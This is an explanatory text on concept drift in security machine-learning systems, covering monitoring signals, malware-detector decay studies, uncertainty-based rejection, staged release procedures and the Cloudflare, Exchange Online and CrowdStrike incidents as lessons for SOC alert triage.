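A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites a standard definition of concept drift as a change over time in the relation between the input data and what the model predicts. Security teams often use "drift" more loosely, for any change that makes the training data outdated. The right repair depends on what has changed.

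### Four kinds of drift

| What changes | Example | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A malware author rewrites a program until scanners stop flagging it | Often none, until a replay, an audit or an outsider reveals a missed attack |
| Normal activity | The company starts using software built with unfamiliar tools | False positives jump for one alert type, starting on one date |
| Logging | An update renames a field that the model reads | Blank or constant values, and scores that bunch together |
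| The organisation's standards | The SOC withdraws a rule that allowed developers' tests | Analysts overturn more verdicts on alerts that look the same as before |

Attackers change their methods partly to evade detectors. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites research that found malware developers often submit early versions to VirusTotal and revise the code until no engine flags it. When that malware is later used in an attack, the SOC may never learn that its detector missed it.

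When standards change, the right answer changes while the data stay the same. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) considers only shifts in which the correct label for a given program stays fixed. That is reasonable for malware, since a program that steals passwords is malicious in any year. But a triage verdict can depend on current policy, so a SOC can learn little about this kind of drift from studies of malware.

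Retraining on recent data helps with new attacks and new normal activity if the labels are good. After a logging change, the team should repair the data first, or the model will learn to ignore a field it needs. After a change in standards, someone has to relabel the affected old examples, or the model will learn from contradictory labels.

### What a team can watch without labels

Verdicts arrive late and cover few of the alerts a machine closes. Some warning signs are available at once:

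| Signal | Example of a warning | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing logs | A source that sends 1,000 records an hour goes silent | A sensor or connection has failed |
| Inputs | A field is suddenly blank in 30% of records | The log format has changed |
| Scores | Almost every alert gets the same score | The model no longer receives useful inputs |
| Alert volume | One alert type triples overnight | New software, a bad rule or a real attack |
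| Share deferred | The machine passes 25% of cases to people instead of 10% | Unfamiliar activity |

A failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, shows why a model's scores are worth monitoring. Cloudflare's bot-detection model relies on a file that lists its inputs. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries in the file, pushing it past a limit of 200 inputs. According to Stas in Ops (2025), Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed, while the older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0. Customers use these scores to decide which visitors to block (Computer Weekly). A check for identical scores would have quickly caught the fault in the older software, which a check that the software was running would have missed.

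To detect less obvious changes, a team can measure how far the inputs have shifted. One measure is the Jeffreys divergence, which *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used to compare Android apps from different years. For each value a field can take, let p be its share of records in a reference period and q its share now. The divergence is the sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all values. It is 0 if the shares stay the same, and 0.16 if two browsers' shares of sign-ins go from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%.

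The new browser may be harmless, so a large divergence doesn't show that detection has become worse. Attacks can also change without causing a large divergence. If five of a day's 50,000 alerts belong to attacks and the attackers change all their methods, the overall shares move by at most 0.01 percentage points, which ordinary daily variation would hide.

Measuring precision, recall and calibration requires labels, as does checking whether a model's confident verdicts are right more often than its doubtful ones. The monthly audit and the replayed attacks therefore have to continue even when every label-free signal looks normal.

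### Steady alarms and falling recall

Haque and colleagues collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They counted an app as malware if at least four VirusTotal engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for a first test, and then tested them on later years without retraining. Two of the four were LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up a weight for each feature of an app:

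| | Held-back months, 2013–14 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM: malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| LightGBM: false-positive rate | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Linear SVM: malware missed | 4.8% | 55.6% | 69.9% |
| Linear SVM: false-positive rate | 4.1% | 4.7% | 1.3% |

Suppose a company scans 10,000 apps a month, of which 100 are malware. At the first set of error rates, the SVM would raise about 500 alarms, 95 of them real. At the 2016–17 rates, it would raise about 511 alarms, 44 of them real. Alarms would rise by only 2%, but the SVM would miss 56 malicious apps instead of 5. At the 2018–25 rates, it would raise only about 156 alarms, and a manager could mistake the shorter queue for an improvement.

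Analysts who recorded a verdict on every alarm would see precision fall from 19% to 9% between the first two periods. This is a useful warning, but they might attribute the fall to a month with less malware, which would also lower precision.

LightGBM's F1 fell from 97.5% in the first test to 59.5% and then 47.2%. The miss rate is better evidence of drift, because F1 also falls when malware becomes scarcer, even if the detector is just as good. The collection has less malware for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025, so the change in the mix of apps may explain part of the sharp drop in F1 from 2016 to 2017.

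F1 didn't decline steadily. It was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, then dropped again from 2023 to 2024, so a model's age is a poor guide to its accuracy in any particular year. The test is harsher than normal practice, since few teams would leave a detector unchanged for a decade.

### Detectors that keep learning

Monthly retraining didn't prevent a decline in a more recent test. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) introduced AURORA, a method for checking whether a detector and its confidence scores remain reliable over time. The study applied it to ten Android malware detectors first trained on 67,953 apps from 2021. Each month from January 2022, every detector classified the new apps and then received labels for 400 of them, usually those it was least sure about. The reported results cover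 the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

All ten detectors' F1 scores fell by between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points a month, or roughly 23 to 47 points in total if the rate was constant. The best detector averaged only 43.5%. Even this test was easier than real use, because the labels arrived immediately and the researchers treated them as correct.

When Herzog and colleagues also ran some of the methods on three older collections of Android apps, F1 declined slowly, stayed level or rose. The newer collection, Hypercube, is closer to real use because it has one malicious app for every nine harmless ones and all its apps come from a single market. But its apps are labelled as malware if as few as two VirusTotal engines flag them, so it probably includes more doubtful labels than the collection by Haque and colleagues. These results vary too much for a SOC to schedule retraining by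 a standard rate of decay.

### Rejecting uncertain cases

One response to drift is to withhold a detector's verdict on unfamiliar files. An early system, Transcend (2017), and its successor, Transcendent (2022), do this with conformal evaluation. The method compares a new file with labelled examples of the class the detector predicted, and withholds the verdict if the file fits that class unusually badly.

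Herzog and colleagues compared 16 combinations of detector and confidence score. At the start of each month, they set a threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six, equal to 11.7% of the apps that arrived during the test. These are some of the results:

| Detector and confidence score | F1 on all apps | F1 on accepted apps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, a neural network, with its own confidence | 38.5% | 31.1% |
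| DeepDrebin with one version of Transcendent | 38.4% | 45.4% |
| HCC, another neural network, with its own confidence | 39.1% | 25.8% |
| HCC with a score based on similar training examples | 39.1% | 43.2% |

Rejecting uncertain cases lowered F1 on the rest for nine of the 16 combinations. The predictions in the two HCC rows are identical, so their results differ only because the two scores reject different apps. A score lowers F1 if it mostly rejects malware that the detector had correctly identified. In a SOC, the rejected apps would go to analysts, who might still recognise that malware, so a lower F1 on the accepted apps does not necessarily make the whole system worse.

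The number of mistakes left among the accepted apps matters more for auto-closing. The 400 least certain apps each month contained between 17% and 31% of the detector's errors, compared with 11.7% for 400 apps chosen at random. Rejecting the least certain apps therefore catches more errors than random review, but even the best score left more than two-thirds of the errors among the accepted apps. Some detectors made mistakes even in their most confident verdicts. DRMD, which had the highest F1, was wrong on 13% of its most confident 1% of verdicts, while the typical error rate across all verdicts was about 8%.

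The share of rejected apps also gave little warning of the decline. For 13 of the 16 combinations, it averaged below the target while F1 kept falling. DeepDrebin's share showed almost no trend relative to the target, although its F1 fell by 1.2 points a month. One score instead rejected 23.6% of apps, about twice the analysts' planned workload. A SOC should use rejection to catch some individual errors, and use labelled samples and replayed attacks to detect drift.

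### A release procedure

An update made to correct drift can cause a worse failure than the drift itself. The following procedure covers new models and smaller changes to prompts, rules and thresholds. Its time limits and percentages are starting points for a SOC to adjust.

1. **Version everything together.** Give the model, prompt, rules, thresholds, exceptions and data format one release number, and store it with every verdict. If a supplier hosts the model, fix its exact version where possible. Otherwise, run the same test cases every day, because the supplier may change the model without notice.
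2. **Replay past attacks.** Send them through the real pipeline, with the same data format and software as in service. Include the types held out from tuning.
3. **Run the new version in shadow for at least a week.** This covers weekday and weekend activity. Analysts should investigate a sample of the alerts on which the old and new versions disagree.
4. **Release to a few machines or customers.** Choose them at random within each major type of system, so that the first group includes every log format. Volunteers may have unusually tidy networks.
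5. **Set stop limits before the release.** If people choose the limits after seeing the results, they may explain away a bad one. Software should enforce the limits at night and at weekends.
6. **Expand in steps,** for example to 5%, 25% and then 100%, with time at each step for problems to appear.
7. **Keep the old version ready.** Run it in shadow for another month and practise switching back, because it may not be able to read a new log format.

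De La Cruz and colleagues propose that a review board approve each stage. That suits a first release or a new permission, but automatic checks and one independent approval are more realistic for a model retrained weekly.

The team can't take a week to release a rule against an attack already in progress. It can shorten each stage of the release, perhaps to an hour on a few machines, without skipping any.

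Restoring an old model doesn't restore the data it relies on. AACT, the filter at Sophos, uses live counts of recent verdicts. If a filter like this were rolled back, the older version would still use counts that include any wrong verdicts the newer one had contributed to. The team also needs a saved copy of the counts and exceptions, or a way to rebuild them without data from the faulty period.

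### A stop limit with numbers

In the SOC with 50,000 alerts a day, the filter passes 2% of them to analysts. A new version handles a random tenth of the alerts, or 5,000 a day. If it behaves like the old one, it will pass an average of 100 a day, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10. The team stops the release if the daily count is more than three standard deviations from that average, which means fewer than 70 alerts or more than 130.

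A version that works as expected would fall outside these limits on about one day in 500. A faulty one that cut escalations by 70%, like the update in the audit example, would pass only about 30 alerts on the first day and almost certainly trigger a stop. A version that passed 20% fewer alerts would have only about a 12% chance of triggering a stop on any one day. Over a week, however, the expected total is 700 alerts and the lower limit is 621, and this version would fall below that limit about 99% of the time.

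Two adjustments make the limit more reliable. The team should base the expected number on the share of alerts that the old version passes on the same day, so that a company-wide scan doesn't stop a good release. They should also try the limits on last month's data first, because alerts come in bursts and the daily count varies more than the formula assumes.

This limit can't detect a version that passes the usual number of alerts but picks the wrong ones, so the team also has to replay attacks. Suppose it replays 20 during the first stage and stops the release if the new version misses two or more. A version that misses 2% of attacks would fail this check about 6% of the time, and one that misses 20% would fail about 93% of the time.

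### Exchange Online, spring 2025

A machine-learning filter in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, had two documented failures within ten days. In the first, it marked legitimate emails containing Adobe links as spam. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* dates the failure from 09:04 UTC on 22 April 2025 to 11:04 on 24 April. Microsoft blamed a machine-learning model and fixed the errors by running a process it called "Replay Time Travel" on the affected links, which presumably checked them again.

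The second failure began less than a day later and affected email from Gmail. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's notices, which date the start to 09:24 UTC on 25 April. Microsoft restored the previous version of the model, monitored the result and announced at 16:31 on 1 May that the rollback had worked. The incident lasted up to six days and seven hours, though mail may have returned to normal before the announcement.

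Both times, Microsoft said the model had flagged legitimate messages "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks". This explains little, because a spam filter is meant to flag messages that resemble spam. Returning to an earlier model fixed the Gmail failure, which suggests that an update caused it rather than gradual drift. In its published notices, Microsoft didn't explain what had changed in the model, how it had tested the model or how many customers the failure affected.

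The fault was hard to diagnose from the outside. *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* (janakkhadka, 2025), an administrator's account from 30 April, describes one email that reached one recipient but was quarantined for another. The incident did not at first appear on that administrator's service health page. Two versions of the model running at once could cause this pattern, but so could other faults. A version number on each verdict would have helped to identify the cause.

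Both failures had side effects that restoring a model could not undo. During the Adobe incident, Microsoft's security software also flagged Adobe document links as malicious. According to TechRadar, users then uploaded more than a thousand files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies to ANY.RUN, a malware analysis service. ANY.RUN made the analyses private to stop the leak. Borncity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that customers could create rules to let the mail through during the Gmail incident. A rule that trusts all mail from Gmail also lets in phishing, and it stays in place after the repair unless somebody removes it.

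Ordinary rules can fail in the same way. In February 2026, an updated rule about web links made Exchange Online quarantine legitimate email as phishing. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) dates the incident from 5 to 12 February, and it ended only when Microsoft had released the last of the quarantined messages. After a bad update to a triage agent, a SOC similarly needs to reopen the alerts that the new version closed, since restoring the old version doesn't reopen them.

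Staged release would limit the harm from this kind of error. Suppose a company receives 100,000 legitimate emails a day and a new filter wrongly quarantines 5% of them. The filter would quarantine 30,000 legitimate emails in six days if the company released it to everyone at once. It would quarantine about 100 if the company released it first to 2% of mailboxes and a stop limit halted it after a day.

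### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known argument for staged release is the CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a data format, so it did not involve a misjudgement by a model.

CrowdStrike's software on each computer reads small files of hand-written patterns that describe suspicious behaviour. These files are separate from the company's AI models. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first few updates used a wildcard, which matches anything, in field 21, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July update put a real pattern there. On computers that received it, the software tried to read a 21st value past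 the end of the list, and the computers crashed.

A program had checked the file before release, but it was also written to expect 21 values from the software. The release procedure therefore versions the data format along with everything else and replays attacks through the real pipeline. The new format had also looked safe because several updates had succeeded, but none of them had used the faulty part.

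CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, starting with its own computers and then early adopters. Customers could keep some machines one or two versions behind (CrowdStrike, 2024). But those controls didn't cover the pattern files, which the company designed for quick release in response to new threats. About 99% of installations of the affected type were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

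CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages, waiting at each stage and checking for crashes, slow performance and spikes in false positives. Customers can also choose where and when to install them. If the faulty update had been staged, it would still have quickly crashed the first group of computers, but CrowdStrike could have stopped the release there.

Crashes are easy to detect, but a triage model that starts closing alerts about real attacks would pass every check in that list. Each stage of a triage model's release therefore also needs audits and tests with replayed attacks.

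### Stopping the system and working without it

Any analyst on shift should be able to turn off automatic alert closing without asking permission, because waiting for a manager at night may leave an attack hidden until morning. Automatic closing should resume only after someone has identified the cause of the problem, the system has handled the replayed attacks without errors, and its named owner has approved the restart.

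The first step is usually to remove the model's permission to close alerts but let it keep making recommendations. If its recommendations are misleading people, analysts should hide them or return to the old version. If the old version is also unreliable, for instance because logs are missing, the team has to work by hand.

Few teams can then read everything. The SOC in the audit example receives about 335 alerts a day, which would take 56 hours at ten minutes each. A team of four has 32 working hours a day at most. It should decide in advance what to read first, and the following order is a reasonable start:

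1. Alerts about administrator accounts, critical servers and machines in an open incident.
2. Alerts from rules that have detected real incidents at this site.
3. A random sample of the rest.

The remaining alerts should stay open and marked as unread, so they don't enter the training data as harmless. The team can run them through a working version later.

After a rollback, the security team should use the release number to find alerts that the faulty version closed, then run them through the working version. An analyst should investigate any alert that the working version would not have closed.

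A SOC can rehearse all this by turning the system off for a planned shift twice a year, which also gives analysts some of the practice they need in working without it. The rehearsal will show whether the old version still starts, whether the priority list is up to date and whether the night shift knows how to stop the system.

Emergency changes also need an end date. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations that had made such changes, including who had approved them and whether there was a plan to undo them. In a SOC, the changes to look for are temporary exceptions, borrowed administrator rights and detection rules that someone switched off to shorten the alert queue.
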